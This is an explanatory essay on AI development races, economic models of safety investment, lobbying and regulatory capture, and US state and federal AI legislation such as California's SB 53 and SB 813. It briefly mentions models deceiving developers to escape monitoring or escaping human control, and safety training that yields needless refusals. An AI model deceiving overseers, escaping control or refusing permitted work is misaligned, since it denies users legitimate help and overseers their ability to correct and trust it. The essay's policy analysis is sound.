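Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed other inputs, including the size of the prize, and then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50% on research. The 18 months of racing is therefore an input to the model, while the 69 months is an output. For the same reason, the model can't show that competition is what drives real labs. It does show that impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain racing at that speed in this scenario.

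Devoting 50% to research is not a stable choice at any strength of contest if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Both conditions are plausible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for the risk. Gan replies that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

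When the risk is below 11.8%, the model doesn't fit, but the labs would still race past 50% even without a contest, because the danger is too small to hold them back. At a 25% risk the model does fit, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, but the contest accounts for only 44% of the gap on average. The direction of the result is more believable than any of its figures.

### When fear of disaster stops a race

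Labs in Gan's model choose their research share once, so they can't respond to a rival's later moves. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a constant rate g, while a firm's top speed is 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only if at least one firm goes above the threshold.

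A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's capability grows. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than the threshold. Whether pacing lasts depends on λ, the average danger of racing ahead, adjusted for how soon the danger arrives.

| Danger from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
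| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

If both firms race, they advance faster than the threshold by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When that gain exceeds the danger, even two firms that trust each other would rather race. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. Such a firm gives up the full (1 − g)α by holding back, so it will hold back only if the danger exceeds that amount.

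In the middle region, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9, each of two firms that start level at the threshold gets 0.40 in the paper's units if both pace forever and 0.345 if both race forever, so both would rather pace. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down and then finds its rival still racing gets 0.340 instead of 0.345. A public appeal such as Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 could matter, because a change in expectations might be enough to end the race.

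Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in the middle region. If firms can build models privately for a long time before releasing them, one that cheats can gain a large lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information raises risk, but the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so they can threaten to speed up if they see a rival do so. Companies that release a new model every few months seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

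*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that a bigger catastrophe does nothing to deter a race already under way. Suppose the first firm to launch earns 80 and the second 20, but there is a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out these earnings and costs each firm a further D. The expected payoff is 40 − D/2 for going first and 10 − D/2 for going second, a difference of 30 however large D is. If D is 1,000, a firm expects to lose 460 by going first and 490 by going second, so it still does better by going first. Tan calls the conditions in which firms launch at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as D grows.

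Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about what a firm believes its rival will do. Tan assumes the rival is already accelerating, so waiting doesn't prevent the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's restraint can keep the other restrained. The firms in their model also agree on how dangerous racing is, but real developers disagree widely, and one that thinks the danger is small will race.

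### What people do in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, which were shared if the players tied.

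A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that chance. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would choose Safe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The rules may partly explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. One Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe, and in a nine-round game it carries only a 10% risk even in the most dangerous group.

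The finding in the title came from exploring the data afterwards. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that ignored players' opening moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that being behind lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe again. The rival's last move predicted choices better than being behind did. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by more than 80%.

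This gives some support to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that competitors respond to each other's moves. It is weaker evidence that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival, leaving no comparison group without one. Players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment tests the incentive to win without the hazard externality. A company that could pass part of the loss to others would presumably be less careful than these players.

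### Whether customers will pay for caution

Competition can also reward safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells one AI model to several competing businesses. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, for example, may lose business or pay a fine, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The developer then profits from safety even if it never pays for an accident itself. Competition between the agencies strengthens the effect because an agency with fewer accidents can take sales from the others, so they generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit.

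The developer may still spend too little. Suppose 20 agencies each lose $1 million a year to chatbot errors, and $8 million of safety training would halve those losses for a year. The agencies would save $10 million, so the training is worth doing. But if the developer can bargain for only half of the saving, it would spend $8 million to earn $5 million, so it doesn't invest. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard would raise total investment, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

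The argument works well for errors that hurt the customer who bought the model. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. An agency has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. It pays for the reliability of a product it can use now, and gains nothing if the developer takes longer over the next one. Tsoy also assumes that developers can add safety training without making a model less useful, which is hard because such training easily produces needless refusals.

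Tsoy's model and Gan's can therefore both be right. Customers may pay for much of the work that makes a claims agent accurate, while nobody pays the developer to reduce a danger to the whole world.

### When the rival is another country

A government can impose a common rule on its own companies but not on another country's. If American developers slow down, the argument goes, Chinese developers will take the lead, and the same dangerous technology will come from a government Americans trust less. Tan reports that some policy analyses, including one by Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, describe rigorous safety testing as a tax the United States can't afford in its race with China.

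The argument is much stronger against a long delay than a short one. Gan's common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff period, but the model leaves out foreign competitors, and a country two years behind could overtake well before that period ended. The version that adds no more than 12 months would use up at most half of a two-year lead, though it would leave the risk at 47%. How long a country can delay without being overtaken depends on how far ahead it is, which outsiders can't easily measure.

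The value of finishing first also depends on which danger is worse. Finishing first is very valuable if the main fear is that a hostile state will dominate the others, but if the main fear is losing control of the AI, a catastrophe caused by one's own country is no better than one caused by a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, the secrecy would also make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

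The same article cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A critic of slowing down could argue from this figure that an agreement between two countries won't cover everyone. But the count also weakens the case for racing, because beating China wouldn't by itself stop the least careful of the other programmes.

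### Two tests from 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management was still voluntary, and counts 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. If the race models are right, a company should find a voluntary promise easy to keep until keeping it means falling behind competitors.

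In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

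This is close to what the models predict. The old pledge could have put Anthropic in the position of Gan's careful lab, while under the new policy it stops only when it can do so without losing the lead. But if every developer adopted the same condition, none would pause when the leaders were tied, which is when a race is likely to be most intense. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, two tied firms will both hold back when the danger is high enough.

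One company's decision is weak evidence. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change, and it paused some of its riskier training environments later that year though no pledge required it to. OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice. These pauses were short or partial and followed incidents that embarrassed the companies, so they are evidence that a developer can withstand a brief stop alone, but not that it could withstand the years of delay in Gan's common rule.

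The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a joint promise by competitors. The American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to set up internal controls on its models, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and puts no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

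Under Gan's model, the accord won't slow the race, since each lab gains as much from speed as before. It could still make the race safer if the audits lead companies to do more or better safety research. The 25% safety share gives a rough idea of what that might achieve, but it is five times the model's starting share, and the accord doesn't require any particular amount. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work. An auditor who finds an unguarded route to the internet might prevent more harm than a large increase in research spending.

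Audits could also help companies trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to hold back when they can quickly see what a rival has built, and an outside auditor could report that. The accord doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find, so this benefit depends on what they choose to share.

Turning the accord into law would make its controls binding, but developers could still go as fast as they liked. If the companies agreed on a speed limit themselves, the agreement would be suspect under competition law because rivals would be holding back a product together. Gan thinks regulators could treat a limit on research speed differently from an agreement on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A government limit would avoid much of this difficulty because the companies wouldn't have to negotiate it among themselves.

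## Who pays for safety and who benefits

A limit that binds every developer could benefit the public, and in the two-firm game it benefited the developers too. But legislators rarely pass such a limit unless someone pushes them to. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the people who would gain may not push.

### Why a good rule can lack defenders

Suppose a safety rule is worth $10 to each of 250 million people and costs five AI firms $100 million each. The public gains $2.5 billion and the firms lose $500 million, so the benefit is five times the cost. Now suppose that a $10 million lobbying campaign, for or against the rule, would shift its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. A firm that pays for the whole campaign against the rule saves $20 million on average, twice what it spends. A campaign in favour is worth $500 million to the public,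 50 times its cost, but only $2 to each person.

The public could fund its campaign if each person gave four cents. But people who don't contribute get the same protection as those who do, so each has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding. The five firms have the same incentive, but they can easily see which of them hasn't paid, and any one of them has enough at stake to pay alone.

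Olson thought large groups mostly overcome this by offering members something outsiders can't get, as motoring clubs do with roadside help, or by making people pay. Some people also give money out of conviction, which an argument about self-interest doesn't cover. Even so, business is much better represented than the public. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, reports that companies, trade bodies and professional associations made up 52% of the organised interests in a 2006 directory of Washington representatives, while public-interest groups made up 4%.

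California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, fits Olson's argument only partly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, lists more than 50 organisations that supported it and only nine that opposed it or wanted changes. The bill became law, but its opponents got much of what they wanted. Amendments meant to address their concerns removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. Some of their objections may have been sound, so lobbying power may not fully explain the amendments.

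In Olson's example all the firms are on the same side, but in American politics AI firms are divided. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 to oppose AI safety advocates. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safety rules, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). Anthropic, a frontier developer, was therefore funding the side that Olson expected to be short of money.

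### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, a set of teaching notes, describes his four types.

| | Costs spread over many | Costs concentrated on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread over many** | Majoritarian politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
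| **Benefits concentrated on a few** | Client politics | Interest-group politics |

In majoritarian politics, nobody has a special stake, so parties contest the issue in elections and open debate. In client politics, a small group quietly obtains a benefit at everyone else's expense. In interest-group politics, two organised sides compete and usually bargain. In entrepreneurial politics, a scattered public faces a few organised opponents. The public needs a politician or campaigner who stands to gain from leading it, often after a scandal or disaster.

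AI measures fall into all four types.

| Measure | Who pays | Who benefits | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of frontier developers | A few developers | Everyone exposed to a disaster, and auditors | Entrepreneurial |
| Child-protection rules for chatbots | Chatbot companies, and adults who must prove their age | Children and their families | Entrepreneurial, or interest-group where parents organise |
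| Limits on data centres | AI companies, builders and landowners | Neighbours, and companies that have already built | Interest-group |
| Publicly funded safety research | Taxpayers | Everyone, and the researchers | Majoritarian or client |

Visible victims help child-protection rules pass, but the versions that would cost companies most can still fail. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a package that included age verification and procedures for users who mention suicide (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children*, 2025). But he vetoed another chatbot bill, AB 1064, which the privacy group EPIC says contained more substantial limits.

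Small changes to a measure can move it to another type. Blocking a data centre mostly benefits the people who live near it. Making its owner pay more for electricity could benefit every electricity customer in the area, and several Democratic candidates campaigned for this in 2025 (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). People who want either measure may not noticeably benefit from an audit of a frontier model.

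Public research funding spreads the cost across taxpayers but particularly benefits the institutions that receive the money. Besides its safety rules, SB 53 plans CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing, and calls for placing it at the University of California if possible. The university supported the bill. It may well have supported the safety rules too, but the prospect of hosting the cluster gave it a reason to write a letter of support that ordinary taxpayers didn't have.

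*Assessing the Lay of the Land* favours sorting policies by which groups are organised rather than by who bears the costs, because lawmakers can change who bears the costs. By raising SB 53's revenue threshold, they reduced the number of companies with a strong reason to fight it. They could also have kept the audits and funded them from taxes, so that each taxpayer paid too little to notice. The chapter adds that politicians sometimes protect an unorganised public because they fear it will become angry before the next election.

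Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson's scheme classifies changes in policy. A new audit rule concentrates costs on developers and spreads the benefits. Repealing it later concentrates benefits on developers and spreads the costs, so the repeal is client politics, and the public may not notice it.

### Disasters that do not happen

Even a person who cares about safety can't easily tell whether a safeguard has worked. Suppose it lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 90% with the safeguard and 82% without it. If a voter starts out thinking the safeguard is equally likely to work or do nothing, ten years without a disaster should raise their confidence that it works from 50% to only about 53%. Critics can cite the same ten years to argue that the safeguard wastes money.

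Nobody can identify the people a safeguard has saved. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes this point about future victims of gun violence, who can't organise because they don't yet know who they are. The companies paying for a safeguard, however, can see its cost in their accounts.

The costs also come before most of the benefits. Suppose the five firms pay their $500 million this year, while the public's $2.5 billion arrives as $100 million a year for 25 years. Discounted at 4% a year, those benefits are still worth about $1.6 billion today, roughly three times the cost. But members of the California Assembly face voters every two years, and after two years the rule has cost $500 million and returned $200 million.

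Reports of near misses would make prevention easier to see. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, and from 2027 the state must publish anonymised summaries. But an amendment limited several kinds of incident to those that cause harm. The theft of a frontier model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that the company discovers before anyone is hurt may never appear in the summaries. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring does count without an injury, provided the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

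Alarming news can have some of the same effect. Newsom signed two AI laws in September 2026, just after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, cited that week's news about threats to humanity. The state senate had already approved the final text of McNerney's bill 37 to 0 on 30 August, so the news did not influence that vote.

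### The capture objection

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because it can keep out competitors. If an official controls who may enter a market, the companies already in it have the most to gain from influencing that official. Economists call the result regulatory capture.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how such rules win public support. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because legal shops would be closed. The Baptists supplied the respectable argument, and both groups benefited without having to cooperate.

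David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the same kind of accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). On this view, Anthropic both warns about AI and profits from the effect of those warnings on its market position. Its co-founder Jack Clark did not answer that charge when he called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

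A costly safety law could plausibly benefit a large company by burdening its smaller rivals more. If complying costs $5 million whatever a company's size, it takes 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.01% from one earning $50 billion. The larger company might gladly pay that if the law kept a start-up from taking $100 million of its sales. A law can have this effect whatever its drafters intended. The European procedures, for example, could cost a small supplier more than it would earn from selling its only system.

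SB 53 would be of little use to a company that wanted to burden start-ups. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from its heaviest duties, and those that also haven't trained a model above the law's computing threshold have almost none. Anthropic praised the exemption in its letter of support, saying that smaller companies shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association objected to the exemption. They argued that the law should apply according to how dangerous a model is, not how large its developer is, and cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with powerful models. This is a fair point about safety, but accepting it would have given small developers more to comply with. A revenue threshold makes capture less likely but leaves some dangerous models under lighter rules, and legislators have to choose how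 much of each problem to accept.

Anthropic still had something to gain from SB 53. The law mostly requires what the company says it already did, so compliance would cost it little, while rivals could no longer quietly stop doing the same. Anthropic warned in its letter that without the law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. This is the argument for a common rule, which can benefit every firm it binds. A critic alleging capture therefore has to show that the company profits from the rule at the expense of customers, competitors or public safety, not just that it profits.

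Wilson doubted that regulation normally leads to capture. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* says he thought capture theory was misguided and sent students to study government agencies partly to test it. In his scheme, capture occurs mainly in client politics, and the other three types of politics can produce rules that industry dislikes.

### Laws that the large developers liked

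McNerney's law, SB 813, began as a much better example of what Sacks described. The early 2025 version would have let a private body approved by the state's attorney general certify an AI system as safe. If the system then hurt someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence against lawsuits, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified and counted itself among them. Developers would have gained protection and Fathom might have gained customers, while injured people would have borne more of their own losses.

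Both the Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people who sue companies, opposed that version. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, drops the legal protection. Instead, the state will set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and designate those that meet them. A court may consider an audit as evidence, but it doesn't settle the case. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but those that do may pay it directly, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

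Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. Anthropic had endorsed both bills in August. OpenAI announced its support hours before the signing, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*.

These laws look more like client politics than a barrier against start-ups. Taxpayers cover at least part of the cost. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for a 2025 version of the bill. Auditors gain official standing, and developers can choose to get a respectable audit. A barrier could still appear later, because BSA, a software trade group, warned that a state designation alone can influence customers and courts. If customers come to expect an audit from a designated verifier, start-ups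 will have to buy one even though the law doesn't require it.

A good defence of the laws is also that California had almost nobody to carry out compulsory audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), written in July, describes four bills, including SB 53, whose earlier versions required independent audits, but no such requirement had become law in the state. Business groups had argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed standards. But few people will train as auditors until someone has to buy audits, so a legislature that waits for the profession to mature could wait a long time. The 2026 laws will have been a sensible first step if California uses its new register and criteria to support compulsory audits within a few years. Otherwise, the companies will have gained a seal of approval without any obligation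 to be audited.

### Telling sincere support from self-interest

A company's support for a safety rule is more convincing when the rule costs it money that its rivals don't have to spend. An Illinois bill, SB 315, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have an independent audit every year. According to the July analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill. Since it exempts smaller competitors, the two companies were accepting a cost that start-ups would avoid. They may also have hoped to prevent a harsher law, which would be self-interest but not regulatory capture.

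The timing of an endorsement also helps show whether a company really supports a bill. OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53 in 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and its support for the 2026 bills came too late to affect the vote. Anthropic supported SB 53 while legislators could still have rejected it. A record of the amendments each company requested in private would be better evidence, since a company can praise a bill in public while its lobbyists remove the expensive parts. Legislatures publish companies' letters but not most of their conversations with lobbyists.

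Anthropic's $20 million donation is harder to interpret. It is a real cost, but a company that expected safety rules to bring it $100 million in business would make the same donation. A useful test would be whether Anthropic still supports a rule after the rule starts to hurt it. Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause, which suggests that it won't accept every burden alone, but this is weak evidence about whether it would accept the same burden under a law that also bound its rivals.

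In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of models above a computing threshold and for a power to block unsafe releases, modelled on aviation regulation. These rules would constrain Anthropic far more than SB 53 does. They also fit Stigler's argument much better, because an agency that can block a release can keep out a newcomer. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on the companies they assess. Using that funding to pay for small developers' tests as well would remove some of the barrier to entry.

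Supporters' motives matter less than effects in judging a rule. If the rule in Olson's example also raised prices by $300 million because it shut out a competitor, the public would still be well ahead, but at $3 billion the public would lose, however sincere the rule's supporters were. Motives are more useful for predicting what a supporter will do next. A bootlegger supports Sunday closing laws but not police raids on bootleggers, and a developer that supports audits may resist giving auditors the power to delay a launch.

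### Businesses that profit from safety

Some businesses have a large enough stake in safety to lobby for it without public pressure. Auditors have been the most active. Besides Fathom, the supporters of SB 813 included Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. But auditors are paid for each audit they sell, whether or not it prevents harm, and one that depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. SB 813 forbids tying payment to the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a more lenient verifier next time.

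Injured people and their lawyers also have a concentrated interest. Their opposition to the 2025 version of SB 813 probably helped remove the legal protection, though the Chamber of Commerce opposed that version too. They defend the right to compensation after an accident, which gives developers a reason to prevent accidents. But a company bankrupted by a catastrophe can't pay compensation, so the threat of a lawsuit works best against harms a company could survive.

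Unlike Olson's scattered public, a single insurer can gain a lot from safer AI. If it covers 1,000 companies for up to $10 million each, and better safeguards cut the chance of a full claim from 1% a year to 0.5%, it saves $50 million a year on average. Yet no insurer appears among the listed supporters of SB 53 or SB 813, and neither does any large cybersecurity company, although tougher rules would bring security firms work. Insurers can protect themselves more easily by charging more or refusing to cover AI. In 2025, some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. An exclusion can still encourage safety if it makes businesses afraid to use an unreliable agent.

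Business customers want reliable models, as Tsoy's travel agencies do, but most of their trade associations have lobbied against new rules or asked for weaker ones. Their members may worry that a law aimed at developers will later apply to companies that only use AI. One exception is Elicit, a small company that sells an AI research assistant, which supported SB 53. It isn't a typical customer, though, because it grew out of a non-profit with an interest in AI safety.

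All these businesses have far more at stake in ordinary failures than in catastrophes. An insurer that has sold a $10 million policy pays at most that much, even if the insured company's AI does $10 billion of damage. The insurer bears only 0.1% of the harm, so it has little reason to spend money preventing the rest.

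## The groups that ally for AI safety and what each wants

None of these businesses is likely to win a law on catastrophic risk by itself. Such a law usually needs votes from people who care more about something else, such as jobs, children or the powers of state governments. When groups with different aims form a coalition, how they came together affects how clear their demands are and how long they stay together.

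### How groups with different aims come to agree

Sometimes several groups already want the same measure. Suppose a parents' group wants to know when chatbots harm children, a union when software gets a worker wrongly dismissed, and safety researchers when a model evades its developer's controls. All three can support a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents. Their agreement should be fairly stable because nobody gives anything up, but as more groups join, fewer drafts of the law will be acceptable to all of them. If each group would accept 60% of possible drafts, and their preferences are unrelated, two groups will both accept 36% of the drafts and five groups will all accept only about 8%. Organisers can make the wording vaguer so that more drafts are acceptable to everyone, but members may later disagree about what they signed.

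Groups can also trade votes. In this invented legislature, three blocs of equal size gain or lose from two measures.

| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of frontier models | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Safety rules for chatbots | −2 | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| Both | +3 | +3 | −4 | +2 |

On its own, each measure loses two blocs to one. If A and B agree to support both, both pass, and A and B each end up 3 ahead. But if every loss of 2 were a loss of 4, A and B would gain only 1 each and C would lose 8. The trade would still pass, leaving the three blocs 6 worse off in total. A trade can also collapse halfway, because once the audits are law, A does better by voting against the chatbot rules. Putting both measures in one bill prevents this but makes it hard for voters to tell which one A wanted.

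Supporters of a measure can instead compensate the people it hurts. If audits would cost each of 100 small developers $200,000 a year, a fund of $20 million a year might end their opposition. Everyone can see who gets what, but taxpayers have to fund it, and the developers have a reason to exaggerate their losses. In AI policy, the compensation is often pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Developers accept a federal safety rule, and in return they no longer have to follow different rules in each state. If a later administration stops enforcing the safety rule, the bargain is no longer fair, because the developers keep the pre-emption.

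Groups need the least agreement when they ally against a shared opponent. Each can oppose a bill for its own reasons, but to pass one they have to agree on a text. A blocking coalition can therefore grow within weeks and still have no shared proposal once the bill is defeated.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the ban. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the provision attracted little attention until the House had voted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban and would otherwise have voted no.

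The opponents who then united had rarely agreed on anything. They included the left-wing senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and the host of a popular right-wing podcast.

Republican state officials had practical objections. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, complained that the ban would undo protections for children that the legislature had just passed, and that the legislature wouldn't meet again for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported the bill and Trump's ambitions for AI, but not a provision that took away states' powers to protect their citizens.

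Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, only four Republicans would need to join them. Three Republicans, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main defender, that would have shortened the ban to five years and added some exemptions. Bannon and others angrily contacted her office, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to one on 1 July 2025.

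The ban came much closer to passing than the final count suggests. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbied against the industry's position, told Woolf that everyone had realised the votes for the ban weren't there. Once it was certain to lose, a senator who liked the ban gained nothing by voting for it. The outcome had depended on a handful of Republicans, and a slightly better offer to Blackburn might have saved a five-year version.

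Child protection, states' rights and pressure from Trump's populist supporters seem to have moved those Republicans, and there is little sign that concern about catastrophic risk did. This account comes mostly from people on the winning side, who have some reason to exaggerate their own part. Their victory still helped frontier safety, because a ten-year ban on state regulation would have blocked SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk that California passed later that year. Many of the parents who fought for chatbot laws had probably never heard of SB 53, which covers bioweapons and models that escape human control, but they helped protect it.

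### Pre-emption after the Senate vote

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to pass the ban, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

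The administration could still pressure states. In February 2026 it told the Utah Senate in writing that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it did not pass the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado, which faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, replaced its AI Act in May with a version that EPIC said dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

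In June two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would set federal rules in exchange for pre-empting state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia, one of the signers, said later.

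The two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, states could no longer put new duties on developers covering transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting.

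The bill would still let states pass laws to protect minors, so parents' groups had much less reason to fight its pre-emption than the 2025 ban. But it would override new state rules in exactly the areas that matter most for frontier models. Someone worried about catastrophes could reasonably accept that in exchange for a strong federal law, though they would have no state rules to fall back on if the federal government enforced it badly.

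After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed to change the trade. Her summary of 19 November describes "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. It won't always be easy to tell which law is more protective. If the federal rule required an annual audit by a firm the developer chose, and a state required one every two years by a firm the state chose, a court would have to decide whether frequency or independence protects people better. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when developers use AI to build its own successors with little human involvement.

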